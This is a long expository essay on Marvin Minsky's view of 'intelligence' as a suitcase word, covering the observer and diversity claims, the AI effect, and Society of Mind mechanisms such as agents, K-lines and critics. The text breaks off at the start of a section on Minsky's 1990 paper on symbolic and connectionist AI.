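# Intelligence as a Suitcase Word: Marvin Minsky's View and What It Means for General Intelligence

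## What a suitcase word is

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. The Academy of Achievement credits him with the first randomly wired neural network learning machine, which he built as a graduate student. In 1959 he cofounded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT. He spent much of his later career on a theory of how minds work, which he set out in *The Society of Mind* (1986) and *The Emotion Machine* (2006).

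"Suitcase word" is Minsky's name for a word that packs many different things together and so hides the differences among them. If "intelligence" is such a word, some familiar questions, such as how intelligent a machine is or when machines will overtake people, may have no single answer.

Minsky (1998) explained the term in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, an interview with the online magazine Edge. He said that most of the words people use about their minds, such as "consciousness", "learning" and "memory", are jumbles of different ideas that date from long before anyone had good ways to describe complicated processes. His main complaint was that once a jumble has a name, people treat it as a thing "with no structures to analyze". They look for its essence, fail to find one, and conclude that it is a deep mystery. Minsky thought this was how many people become dualists, who hold that the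 mind lies outside the physical world.

Minsky pointed out that a thing can be hard to explain for two opposite reasons. It may be so elementary that it seems to have no parts, as gravity did before Einstein, or so much more complicated than anyone imagined that nobody can see where to start. He thought consciousness seemed elementary but was actually complicated.

Minsky said that people use the word "memory" "to describe, or rather to avoid describing, perhaps dozens of different phenomena". As a student he read psychology books that tried to explain memory with a few rules, like Newton's laws. He came to believe instead that the brain has hundreds of centres that represent things in different ways, and that some systems hold information briefly before others store it for longer in a place suited to that kind of knowledge.

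Some of those differences are physical. Minsky (2005), in *Resourcefulness*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, noted that short-term memory appears to use short-lived chemicals, so its contents fade unless they are refreshed, while long-term memory depends on proteins that make lasting connections between brain cells. The transfer from short-term to long-term memory can take an hour or more, sometimes a whole day, which would explain why a blow to the head can erase the memory of events leading up to an accident.

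In *Consciousness*, another draft chapter, Minsky (2005) quotes with approval a remark by the philosopher Aaron Sloman that can serve as a test for suitcase words. Sloman thought it pointless to ask how consciousness evolved, what it is for or how to explain it, because there is no one thing for which all the answers would be the same. Each kind of perception, attention or self-control has its own answers. The same is true of memory. An account of how someone holds a phone number in mind for ten seconds will not explain how they still know the way to their old school.

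An ambiguous word causes much less trouble than a suitcase word. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, but people don't look for an essence that the two share. A dictionary lists the meanings separately, and the rest of the sentence usually shows which one the speaker meant. Vague words are fairly harmless too. Two people may disagree about whether a man of 180 centimetres is "tall", but they know they are disagreeing about height, which they can measure. The meanings of "memory" run into one another, so a dictionary is little help, and speakers switch between them without noticing. Measurement doesn't help either, because the word doesn't refer to a single quantity.

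People can still use such words. In *Falling in Love*, the opening chapter of the same draft, Minsky (2005) counts "love" as a suitcase-like word because it covers a parent's love for a child, a patriot's allegiance to a country and a mathematician's devotion to proofs. This range of meanings rarely causes a problem in daily life, because friends usually know what we mean, but it does when somebody tries to build a theory on the word.

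Minsky thought that a word like "consciousness" seems to name something definite because no part of a mind has access to much of what the rest is doing. He also offered a more specific guess. Suppose that several high-level processes tend to run together when a person hits an obstacle. These processes draw on recent memories and the person's models of themselves, work one step at a time, and use symbols or words. If the brain had a detector that switched on whenever all of them were running, the person might take its signal as a sign of a single "Consciousness-Thing". Minsky gave no experiment to support this conjecture, but it shows how several processes could feel like one thing to the person who has them.

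Minsky applied the label broadly. In the Edge interview he called even "philosopher" a suitcase word, because it covers both people who make new theories and people who teach the history of old ones. By that standard, an ordinary word like "cook" would probably qualify too, so calling a word a suitcase proves very little on its own. The label matters only when people have been reasoning as though the word referred to a single thing.

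### The contents of the suitcase interact

Minsky said that consciousness contains perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms "involved in a huge network of intricate interactions". The image of a suitcase can obscure this, because the things packed in a suitcase do not affect each other, and Minsky did not see the mind as a collection of separate parts.

Minsky's telephone example shows why the interactions matter. A person represents a telephone in perhaps a dozen ways: as a dumbbell-shaped object, as something with one end for talking and another for listening, as a means of reaching somebody far away, as something that costs money. A person who gets stuck thinking about it one way can switch to another, but the switch is only useful if it is quick, and that requires the representations to be connected. In *Resourcefulness*, Minsky suggested that the brain links matching features across them,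 and he called such a linked set a "panalogy".

Anyone arguing against Minsky therefore needs to show that mental abilities share a mechanism. Showing that they influence one another, or that they work smoothly together, is not enough, since he expected both.

Minsky's numbers are guesses at how many processes a suitcase word covers, so they matter less than his point that it covers many. In 1998 he said 40 or 50 mechanisms, but in a later interview with Discover he said that "consciousness" confuses possibly 16 different processes. *Consciousness* lists 27 things that a woman's mind did in one short episode, when she heard a car and decided to sprint across the road. They range from recognising a sound to imagining what her friends would have thought, and Minsky called them only the start of a much longer list.

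### Did Minsky call "intelligence" a suitcase word?

People often say that Minsky called "intelligence" a suitcase word. A prominent example is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the MIT laboratory. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) wrote that "think" and "intelligence" are both what Minsky called suitcase words, and used this to criticise predictions about AI. He cited no text, and "intelligence" is not among the suitcase words that Minsky discussed in the 1998 interview.

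Minsky had the idea before he used the term "suitcase word". In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind*, he called "learning" an "omnibus word" for every process that makes lasting changes in a mind, and "memory" an "omnibus term" for many structures and processes whose boundaries nobody has clearly defined. He was harsher about "intelligence", which he did not call an omnibus word. He wrote that people often use it to express the myth that some single entity or element accounts for how well a person can reason. He preferred to apply it to whatever mental skills "we admire but don't yet understand".

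The drafts of *The Emotion Machine* show that Brooks was right. In *Consciousness*, Minsky wrote that "consciousness" is a word for many types of processes, and that the same is true of most everyday words about minds, "such as 'creativity' or 'intelligence'". In *Resourcefulness*, he wrote that how well a mind works out which of its recent steps deserve the credit for a success could be an important aspect of "the suitcase of traits that people call 'intelligence'".

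The attribution is sound, and the wording is Minsky's own, at least as of July 2005, when he was circulating the chapters for comment. He made both remarks in passing, though. He unpacked "consciousness" at length instead, and readers who want the full argument about intelligence have to assemble it from what he wrote about memory, learning and thinking. Brooks's other example is also accurate. In *Thinking*, Minsky (2005) says that thinking "is no single, definite thing" and describes it as a collection of different "Ways to Think".

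### Three claims that come packed together

"Intelligence is a suitcase word" is itself a bit of a suitcase. It can carry any of these claims:

- The naming claim: "intelligence" refers to no single thing.
- The diversity claim: the abilities that people call intelligent come from many unlike mechanisms. A mechanism here is a set of parts and steps that produces an ability, as distinct from the ability itself or a score on it.
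- The observer claim: people call a process intelligent only while they do not understand it.

Minsky held versions of all three claims. The naming claim and the observer claim appear in adjacent sentences of his glossary entry on intelligence. The diversity claim recurs throughout the 2005 drafts. In *Consciousness*, for instance, he argued that we have no reason to suppose the many abilities people attribute to consciousness share one origin, and that it is safer to guess that each has different machinery. But each of the three claims could be true even if the other two were false.

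Minsky's favourite illustration of the diversity claim is the way people judge distance. You can compare a cup with the size of your hand, notice which object overlaps which, or look for haze and fine texture. You can also use the difference between the images in your two eyes or the effort of focusing, or remember where you left the object. Each method fails in some cases. Focusing works only on nearby objects, for example, and quite a few people cannot compare the images from their two eyes. These mechanisms are very different, yet "judging distance" names one definite ability, which anyone can check by measuring. If intelligence were like that, the diversity claim would be true and the naming claim false, and people might keep using the word even after they understood every mechanism.

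Suppose instead that the brain had one learning procedure, which scientists understood completely. Given different experience, this procedure makes one person good at chess, another tactful and a third clever with engines. The diversity claim would then be false. But the naming claim could still be true, because people might still apply "intelligence" to all three skills without any settled idea of what the skills had in common or which person was the most intelligent.

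The observer claim is about how people use the word "intelligence". Even if intelligence were a single faculty with a single mechanism, people could still stop using the word once they saw how it worked. Similarly, a card trick looks like magic until somebody shows you how it works, and that would be true even if every card trick used the same sleight of hand.

A survey of how people use the word could refute the observer claim without affecting the diversity claim. Testing the diversity claim requires finding out what happens inside brains or machines.

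### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

Adding "general" makes things worse, because people use "general intelligence" for at least three different things.

The most ordinary meaning of "general intelligence" is breadth of ability, such as that of a friend who can fix a tap, read a contract and calm a frightened child. Minsky used the phrase this way in Edge's *Smart Machines*, where he recalled that none of the early expert systems showed "what a person would call general intelligence": the chess programs could not recognise text, the programs that recognised text could not prove theorems, and the theorem provers could not play competent chess.

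"General intelligence" can also mean a single cause of many abilities. A strong heart and good lungs make somebody better at running, swimming and climbing stairs. General intelligence in this sense would be whatever makes somebody better at many kinds of mental work.

A school can average each pupil's marks in mathematics, French and history into an overall score and rank the whole year by it, whether or not anything in the pupils connects the three subjects.

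It is a mistake to switch between these meanings. A pocket knife has breadth, but no common cause makes both its blade and its corkscrew work. Any set of marks has an average, so we learn nothing about causes by computing one.

Minsky's attitude differed from one meaning of "intelligence" to the next. He wanted breadth. He called something close to it "resourcefulness", and in 1998 he said that explaining it in humans should be the first priority. He doubted that breadth had one common cause, and attributed it to people having many ways to do each thing. As for scores, he complained in *Resourcefulness* that a single number is "opaque" because someone who sees only the number 12 cannot tell whether it came from 5 plus 7, 9 plus 3 or 27 minus 15. He was writing about connection strengths in neural networks, but the same problem applies to school marks, since two pupils with identical averages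 may be good at entirely different subjects.

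## Why Minsky would not define intelligence

Minsky kept returning to the observer claim for nearly thirty years. *Some Methods of Artificial Intelligence and Heuristic Programming*, a paper for a 1958 symposium, argued that a judgement of intelligence reflects what we understand more than what machines do. He repeated the point in talks. In 1962 Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, described Minsky's view that an activity looks intelligent to an observer who can't see how it gets its results, and that once the observer works it out, he feels a little fooled and calls it merely mechanical. Weizenbaum concluded sarcastically that the programs with the highest IQs must be the ones so complicated, or so badly documented, that their own authors can no longer follow them.

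Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) surveyed the methods programmers then had for getting computers to solve difficult problems. He called these methods heuristics, meaning tricks that improve a program's performance overall even if they sometimes fail. One example is planning. If a problem takes 20 steps and each step offers 10 choices, a blind search faces 10²⁰ possibilities, which was far too many to try. But if the program can find four intermediate goals, the problem breaks into five searches of four steps each, which take at most 50,000 trials in total. An observer who didn't know the arithmetic might credit the program with insight, when it had split one long search into five short ones.

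Claude Shannon's machine for playing a variant of the board game Hex is an even better example. The board was a network of equal resistors. One player tried to connect two edges by short-circuiting resistors, and the other tried to break the connection by removing them. The machine's only strategy was to put a voltage across the board and pick the resistor that carried the most current. Minsky reported that it played extremely well, though he later found a way to beat it on large boards.

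Near the end of the survey, Minsky admitted that he had found nothing he could isolate as intelligence. He expected programmers to build great problem solvers by combining such devices, but "in no one of these will we find the seat of intelligence". He thought the question of what intelligence "really is" was more aesthetic, or one of dignity, than technical. To him the word meant little more than a group of performances that "we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it to "depth" in mathematics, where a theorem seems deep until you really understand the proof, and then seems trivial.

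Minsky was partly generalising from what programmers see in their own programs. The high-level routines only call other routines, and the low-level routines that do the work are loops of trivial operations. A person who looks for intelligence in either won't find it, and may conclude that computers can't think. Minsky thought this was a bad inference, because a human mind might look much the same if we could inspect it the same way.

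In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) gave a more general reason to distrust definitions. His example was STUDENT, a 1965 program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems written in English. STUDENT relied on the guess that "is" usually means "equals". It had no information about what "Bill's father's uncle" meant and only detected that the phrase resembled "Bill's father". With a couple of hundred such tricks, it sometimes got the right answers. Minsky answered "Why bother" to the question of whether STUDENT understood the words. He saw no need to define old words like "understand", and thought it more useful to ask whether what we call meanings are also just clever bags of tricks.

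For Minsky, even the number three has no single meaning. You can recognise three things by counting them aloud or by matching them one by one against a standard set. A strict definition keeps one method and discards the rest. Minsky said this suits mathematicians, who want an argument to fail at the slightest error so that they notice the error, but is bad psychology.

Minsky may be right about what people have in mind when they use the word, but scientists also define terms to make sure that two laboratories are measuring the same thing. A definition of intelligence could do that without capturing everything the word means to people.

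### The argument with the critic

Minsky's best-known statement on the subject is *Intelligence*, a one-page section (7.1) of *The Society of Mind*. In it, he argues with an imaginary critic who keeps asking for a definition.

The critic first asks how we can be sure that stones and streams are not intelligent in some way nobody has conceived. Minsky replies that we shouldn't use the same word for different things unless they are alike in some important way, and that plants and streams don't seem very good at solving the kinds of problems we think need intelligence. The reply is slightly surprising, since Minsky held the diversity claim. If the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour are all different, the important likeness has to be in what they achieve.

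The critic then asks what is so special about solving problems, and why Minsky won't define the word precisely. Minsky answers that an author's job is to use words as other people do. Where "intelligence" appears in his book, it means what people usually mean by it, "the ability to solve hard problems".

The critic questions what counts as hard, because the pyramids took a lot of human intelligence, yet tiny coral animals build reefs on an even larger scale. Minsky answers that the animals don't solve anything. An individual bird doesn't discover how to fly but uses a solution that evolution took countless years to produce, and a beaver building a dam does the same.

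This adds the condition that the solver must find the solution for itself, which rules out more than Minsky seems to notice. Most human skills also rely on solutions that other people found. As he had pointed out in 1982, Galileo never managed to invent calculus, but any good student can learn it today. A student who does an integral is using a method that somebody else found, much as the beaver is. Minsky could say that the student had to learn the method, and that learning it was a hard problem. That seems right to many people, but it would make learning the mark of intelligence, which he doesn't claim in the dialogue.

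Finally, the critic argues that if evolution found the solutions, it must be intelligent. Minsky disagrees, because people also use the word "intelligent" to emphasise swiftness and efficiency, and evolution is too slow for us to see it as intelligent.

This is his weakest answer. He doesn't say how fast is fast enough, and a programmer can run a simulated evolution overnight. Efficiency is a better criterion than speed, since a faster computer doesn't reduce the number of blind trials the process needs. Minsky came closer to this criterion in 1982, when he contrasted random trial and error with programs that use advice about what is likely to work. But a definition based on efficiency would still need to say how few trials count as efficient.

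At this point Minsky stops adding conditions. He says it isn't wise to treat an old, vague word as though it must refer to something definite, and that it is better to explain how we use it. Our minds contain processes that let us solve problems we consider difficult, and "'Intelligence' is our name for whichever of those processes we don't yet understand". He knew that some people would dislike a definition whose meaning is bound to keep changing, but he thought it should change.

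In *Fundamentals of AI*, a tutorial sheet for University of Edinburgh students, Smaill asked them to separate the assertions on this page that have a supporting argument from those that don't. The famous sentence about processes we don't yet understand probably belongs with the unsupported ones. Minsky compares the concept to a stage magician's trick and to "the unexplored regions of Africa", but he gives no evidence about how people use the word.

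### Two accounts on one page

Minsky has said both that intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems and that it is a name for processes we don't yet understand. These can't both be definitions. If a program plays excellent chess and its author understands every line of it, the program is intelligent by the first description, because it solves hard problems, but not by the second, at least for its author.

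We can't save both by saying that a problem stops being hard once we understand how to solve it. Anybody who has finished school understands how to multiply, but multiplying two twenty-digit numbers in your head is still very hard.

The accounts are better read as describing different things. "The ability to solve hard problems" is what people mean by the word, and the observer claim describes when they are willing to apply it. Minsky's wording supports this reading, since he offers to explain how we use the word instead of what it means, and puts "definition" in quotation marks. His definitions of AI also fit this reading. *AI Evaluation* (2014) quotes an older one, in which AI is the science of getting machines to do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by" humans. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind*, AI is about getting machines to do things "that people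 consider to require intelligence". The older definition assumes that some tasks require intelligence, while the newer one assumes only that people think they do.

The two accounts are then consistent, but the observer claim becomes much less radical, because it is only about the people who use the word "intelligence" and doesn't show that the word names nothing.

### Is intelligence in the eye of the onlooker?

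Alan Turing said something very similar a decade before Minsky. *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One man might consider an object intelligent while another might not, because the second man "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that as soon as you can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, you regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

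An obvious objection is that this makes intelligence relative to the observer. If a chess player calls a program intelligent and its programmer says it isn't, then on a literal reading of the observer claim both are right, given what each knows. But they surely think they are disagreeing about the program.

Proudfoot's interpretation of Turing, in which intelligence is a response-dependent concept like colour, suggests a reply. Something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Redness therefore depends on observers, but someone looking at a car under an orange street lamp can still get its colour wrong. Similarly, according to Proudfoot, Turing holds that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the imitation game, who questions a hidden computer and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

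A standard observer, like the one used for colour, would probably not help Minsky. A better look at a colour improves your judgement of it. But according to the observer claim, the person who sees the mechanism best sees no intelligence in it, so the standard observer would have to be fairly ignorant of how the machine works. Turing did exclude experts on machines from being interrogators. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he expected them to explain away the possibility of machine intelligence. Minsky never chose a standard observer. He would probably have accepted that intelligence is relative to the observer, since he didn't plan to build a theory on the word.

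A worse problem is that the wording of section 7.1 implies, absurdly, that a mind loses its intelligence once somebody fully explains it. If neuroscientists worked out every process in a woman's brain, she would no longer count as intelligent, even though she could still solve the same problems as before.

Minsky had put it more carefully in 1961, when he wrote that once we understand the structure and program of a human mind, "the feeling of mystery (and self-approbation) will weaken". He was predicting only a change in our feelings, which could happen without any change in the woman's abilities.

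His two comparisons from 1986 also differ on this point. Learning how a magician's trick works shows that there was never any magic. But explorers who reached the unexplored regions of Africa found rivers and mountains that had been there all along, and only the word "unexplored" stopped applying. Minsky did not separate the two comparisons, but the Africa one fits his view much better. It doesn't imply that a thing disappears once it is understood. The regions also had little in common except that outsiders hadn't mapped them, which is close to the naming claim about intelligence.

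It also isn't clear that understanding always spoils admiration. A teacher can follow every line of a pupil's proof and still think the pupil is clever. Minsky partly anticipated this when he added, in brackets, that people may still wonder how somebody discovered a proof that now seems trivial. The teacher understands the proof but not how the pupil found it.

### The AI effect

The best evidence for the observer claim is a habit known as the AI effect. People assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking".

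Weizenbaum described the same reaction in *ELIZA* (1966), his paper on the chatbot. Once somebody explains a program's inner workings in plain enough language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that". The opposite habit, readily imagining intelligence in a computer's behaviour, is called the ELIZA effect after his program. Together, the two effects suggest that people are impressed by a program until they learn how it works, much as Minsky would predict.

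But people also stop calling a system intelligent just because they have got used to it. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of speech recognition, which much of the public came to regard as just a tool after Siri and Alexa made it ordinary. Very few of those people can have found out how it works, so the observer claim doesn't explain why they changed their minds.

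The same paper points out that someone who says "That's not really AI, that's just..." may be reserving "AI" for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Such a speaker has kept the same standard all along and thinks the program doesn't meet it.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a better explanation of the AI effect than Minsky's, at least for programs like the early chess players. People learn to play chess well by using a general ability to acquire skills, which would also let them learn many other things, so skill at chess is a good sign of intelligence in people. A chess program may have the skill only because researchers built it in. Chollet argues that talk of an "AI effect" confuses the process of intelligence, which went on in the researchers, with the artefact it produced. On this view, the critics who changed their minds about chess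 had learned that it was a poor test for machines, and didn't have to change what they meant by "intelligence".

Although birds fly well, Minsky likewise gave them no credit for solving the problem of flight, because they did not come up with the solution themselves. If that is fair, it is hard to object when critics deny a chess program credit for the same reason.

We could test the two explanations against each other if we had a machine that learned a wide range of new skills by itself and whose workings we understood completely. The observer claim predicts that people would refuse to call it intelligent, while Chollet's account implies that they should have no trouble doing so. Human grandmasters don't settle the matter, because we don't fully understand how they play, even though people still call them clever.

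Even if Minsky were right about this habit of speech, it need not show what a word refers to. People used to call whales fish, though whales were always mammals. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) warned against looking to common usage for the meaning of "think", because something like a Gallup poll would then settle whether machines can think, which he called absurd.

Minsky's best reply would be that we can point to a whale, whereas anyone who thinks "intelligence" names a real thing, and that people have just used the word carelessly, has to say what that thing is. This is a fair demand, but we can't tell from how people use the word whether anyone can meet it.

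### What the observer claim implies about language models

Weizenbaum's joke about programs whose authors have lost track of them has more or less come true. The companies that build large language models set up a training process that automatically adjusts billions of numbers, and they can't fully explain how the resulting model solves a given problem. By Minsky's wording, language models are excellent candidates for the word "intelligent" because they solve problems that people consider hard, using processes that we don't yet understand.

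Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, argued against the idea of thinking machines on the grounds that a computer only does what somebody tells it to. Minsky replied in 1961 that this doesn't mean the programmer knows everything that will happen. A programmer may set up an evolutionary system whose limits he can't work out, just as a mathematician can't know all the consequences of a set of axioms.

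The same reply applies to the common remark that a language model "just predicts the next word". The remark may sound like the AI effect, but the people who make it haven't explained the model. They know what its builders trained it to do, not how it does it. Similarly, you can know that evolution favours animals that leave more offspring and still have no idea how a brain does algebra.

The observer claim is less useful for explaining why experts disagree about these models. Two researchers who know equally little about what goes on inside a model may still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so their ignorance can't explain the disagreement. They are more likely to disagree about whether the model worked out its answers or exploited solutions that people had already written down. Minsky and his critic were arguing about the same thing when they discussed birds.

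The claim also doesn't help in judging what a model can do. A complete explanation of a language model might lead people to stop calling it intelligent, but the model would still solve every problem it solves now.

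## How many simple mechanisms could make one mind

Anyone who accepts the diversity claim has to explain how a collection of unlike mechanisms could behave like one mind. Minsky tried to do this in *The Society of Mind*. In the prologue, he promised to explain how small, mindless processes could together produce intelligence.

Minsky called these parts agents, though they are much smaller than the AI agents that companies now sell. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares a typical one to a simple subroutine in a computer program. He also warns against taking "society" too literally, because Minsky's agents are highly specialised, unlike people, who can do all sorts of jobs.

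The idea came largely from building a robot. In the 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with him at MIT, wanted to combine a camera, a mechanical hand and a computer into a machine that could play with children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, Minsky recalled that this took several years and hundreds of little programs. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* describes how proud the researchers had been when the computer saw a single well-lit cube well enough to add it to a tower. A few years later, the machine could take apart a pile of blocks that partly hid one another and rebuild it in mirror image.

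No single method worked well by itself. For example, the robot could rarely tell an object's shape from the camera alone, and also needed knowledge about which kinds of objects it was likely to see. Minsky said this experience taught him more about societies of mind than psychology had.

### Building a tower

In *The World of Blocks*, Minsky asks the reader to imagine a child with an agent called Builder that specializes in making towers. The job is too complicated for one simple agent, so Builder switches on others. One of them, Add, puts one more block on the tower. Even that is too much for a single agent, so Add uses Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to pick out a block. Get uses only Move, which brings the hand to the block, and Grasp, which closes the hand around it. Put uses Move again to carry the block to the top.

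These small jobs are harder than they sound. See has to recognise blocks of any colour and size, in any light, even when partly hidden. Move has to keep the arm from hitting the tower or the child's face. Find must never pick a block that is holding up the tower, so it can't go by appearance alone and needs some information about what the child is trying to do. If the tower starts to sway, some agent has to work out whether the foundation is weak, a joint isn't square or the last block went on too roughly.

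Minsky thought adults find all this obvious because they have forgotten learning it. He argued that common sense is more complex than many kinds of expertise. In the *Glossary and Bibliography*, he explained that an expert may know a great deal but usually represents that knowledge in only a few ways, whereas common sense needs many kinds of representation.

Builder seems to know how to build a tower when you watch it from outside, but inside there are only a few switches that turn each other on and off. Minsky used two words for these views. An agency is a group of parts considered by what it achieves as a unit, and an agent is a part simple enough to understand. A driver treats the steering wheel as an agency for turning the car, while a mechanic sees it as one agent among many, which turns a shaft that turns a gear.

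In *Components and Connections*, Minsky says that to understand a system, we need to know how each part works, how it interacts with the parts connected to it, and how these local interactions add up to what the system does. A list of the agents wouldn't explain how they build the tower, because you couldn't predict what Builder does without knowing which agents work for which.

Minsky also required that no agent be intelligent itself. Otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. Whenever an agent has a complicated job, the theorist has to replace it with a group of agents that do simpler ones. This rule is good because it stops a theory from explaining intelligence by assuming it. But Minsky didn't always finish this process. He admitted that Find would have to "understand" the scene in terms of the child's goal, and that this called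 for further theories of understanding and of goals.

### Memory, goals and growing up

Minsky's theory of memory relies on a kind of agent called a K-line, short for "knowledge-line". Minsky (1979) explains in *K-Lines* that you create a K-line for an idea you want to remember. When activated later, the K-line puts part of your mind back into a state like the one you were in when you had the idea.

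When you mend a puncture for the first time, a K-line connects to the agents that are active, and the next flat tyre switches them on again. Singh points out that these memories can include false starts and surprises as well as the solution. A new K-line doesn't have to connect to every active agent. In *Societies of Memories*, Minsky gives the example of remembering a kite you saw. You recognised it with the help of older memories, so the new K-line can connect to the older K-lines that were active at the time instead.

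Minsky explained goals with difference-engines. A difference-engine contains a description of a desired state, compares it with the present state and acts to reduce the differences. If the child wants a tower of five blocks and has three, the difference is height, so the machine switches on Add. It compares again after each block until no difference is left. The method comes from the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. Minsky liked it because it let him talk about a goal without mentioning a person who has it. Different agencies in the same head could have different goals, and the person might not know.

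Papert suggested that children's thinking often improves because it becomes better organised. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children tend to say there is more water after it is poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, uses three agents to explain why this answer changes as children get older. Tall signals "more" because the water is higher, Thin signals "less" because the column is narrower, and Confined signals "the same" because nobody has added or removed any.

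In the older child, a new manager called Appearance supervises Tall and Thin. When those two conflict, Appearance gives no answer, and another manager, History, uses Confined to decide. The child now gets the right answer, although the three original agents have not changed. Papert's principle is Minsky's name for the general idea that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing existing skills.

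The grouping has to be right, because a manager that grouped Tall with Confined instead would only make things worse. Minsky suggested that the processes that form groups must somehow use similarities between agents, but he didn't say how those processes detect the similarities. He also offered no experiment to show that children acquire new managers rather than, say, a rule that pouring never changes an amount. His account does show that a mind could gain an ability without any new low-level skill, which is useful to know when a child or a machine suddenly improves.

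### Why eight methods can be better than one

Minsky's best example of the value of diversity is judging distance. Besides the methods already described, such as comparing a cup with your hand or using the difference between what your two eyes see, you can judge by motion, because nearby objects seem to move faster than distant ones. You can also judge by height, because if two objects stand on the same level floor, the one that looks higher is further away. When an imaginary student in his drafts of *The Emotion Machine* objects that two or three methods would surely be enough, Minsky (2005) replies that we make hundreds of these judgments in almost every waking minute and yet scarcely ever fall down the stairs.

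Minsky gave no odds, but a rough calculation makes his point clearer. Suppose you have eight methods, each fails one time in five, and the failures are independent. The probability that all eight fail together is

(1/5)⁸ = 1/390,625,

or about once in 390,000 cases. A collection of fairly bad methods could therefore be extremely reliable.

Real failures are not independent. Suppose seven of the eight methods need light, the eighth is your memory of where things are, and you make one judgment in a hundred in the dark. In the dark, all seven visual methods fail at once, and memory still fails one time in five. All eight therefore fail together in about 1/100 × 1/5, or one case in 500, which is nearly 800 times as often as if their failures were independent.

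Doubling the number of visual methods would hardly change this figure. Adding one method that doesn't need light, such as feeling for the object with your hand, would reduce it to about one in 2,500, if that method also failed one time in five, independently of the others. The protection comes from having methods that fail for different reasons, so Minsky needs mechanisms that are unlike each other, not just a lot of them.

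The figure of one in 390,000 also assumes that you can always tell which methods have worked. If you picked a method at random, you would be wrong one time in five, as if you had only one. Even if the methods failed independently, relying on a majority of the eight would fail about one time in 18. You could do better because wrong estimates often disagree with each other, but most of the benefit of having eight methods depends on knowing which to trust.

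Sometimes it is easy to tell that a way of judging distance won't work. A blank wall has no texture, so you know you can't judge its distance by texture. But if you mistake a toy car for a real one, you will badly misjudge its distance and feel quite sure you're right.

Averaging isn't much help either. If one method puts a wall at one metre and another puts it at nine, the average is five, which may be wrong even if one of the methods is right. Minsky's noncompromise principle is that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and let a third decide.

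### Critics, selectors and panalogies

In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) proposed that a mind knows when to abandon a method because it has "critics", each of which recognises one type of problem or obstacle. When a critic finds enough evidence of its type of problem, a "selector" switches on a way of thinking that may help. For instance, you might reason by analogy if a problem seems familiar, or change how you describe it if it seems unfamiliar. If it is still too difficult, you might divide it into parts, and if nothing else works, you might ask someone for help.

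Several critics may respond at once. Minsky listed some ways to choose between them: give each critic a priority, follow the one with the strongest response, follow the one with the most specific advice, or have them compete in a kind of market. He thought such simple rules would fail in complicated situations, so he added higher-level critics that watch the lower ones. If too many critics respond, the person should describe the problem in more detail. If too few respond, a more abstract description may help. After a series of failures, the person may need to use a different set of critics.

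Switching also has to be quick, which is the purpose of panalogies, the linked representations described earlier. One of Minsky's examples is a chair, which can be described as a physical structure or as a way to make someone comfortable. In the first description, the legs support a seat and a back. In the second, the seat holds the person's weight, the chair's back supports theirs, and the legs raise them to a convenient height. Both descriptions include the seat, back and legs, so a person who has linked the descriptions can switch between them without starting again.

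Something similar may happen when you walk around a room. Every step changes the images on your retinas, and some walls go out of sight, but you don't think they have vanished. Minsky suggested that you expect an ordinary room to have four walls before you even enter it, and attach what you see to places in that stable framework. If you store the chair's location as "near the north wall", you don't have to update it when you turn round, but you may trip over the chair if someone moves it without telling you.

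Panalogies are a plausible explanation of how people switch between methods so quickly, but they don't determine which method is right. Links between two descriptions of a chair make it easy to use either, and the critics have to choose between them.

### The causal diversity matrix

Minsky also wanted to know which methods suit which problems. He sketched a chart called the causal diversity matrix, which sorts problems by how many causes matter and how large an effect each cause has.

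Statistical methods and neural networks should work well when many causes each have a small effect. For example, a program can decide whether part of a picture shows skin or cloud by adding up evidence from a large number of pixels, none of which matters much alone. Symbolic logic is more suitable when a few causes have large effects, as in checking a computer program, where changing one bit can change everything the program does. Analogy and reasoning from past cases suit problems with a moderate number of causes that have moderate effects, as in many social situations.

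Two opposite corners of the chart hold easy problems, which have few causes with small effects, and intractable ones, which have many causes that all have large effects. The advice for the intractable ones is to find a better way to represent them.

The chart was a first draft, and the borders between its regions were never firm. Statistical methods had already done well at parsing sentences, a task researchers used to do with rules. Neural networks now prove theorems too, although whether they use one mechanism or many is a separate question. People can still test the chart's prediction that no method should be best in every region.

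### Minsky's case for diversity

Minsky gave his main arguments for the diversity claim in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). At the time, AI researchers were divided between those who built programs out of symbols and rules and "connectionists", who trained networks of simple units by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Minsky thought each side was wrong to expect its approach to do everything.

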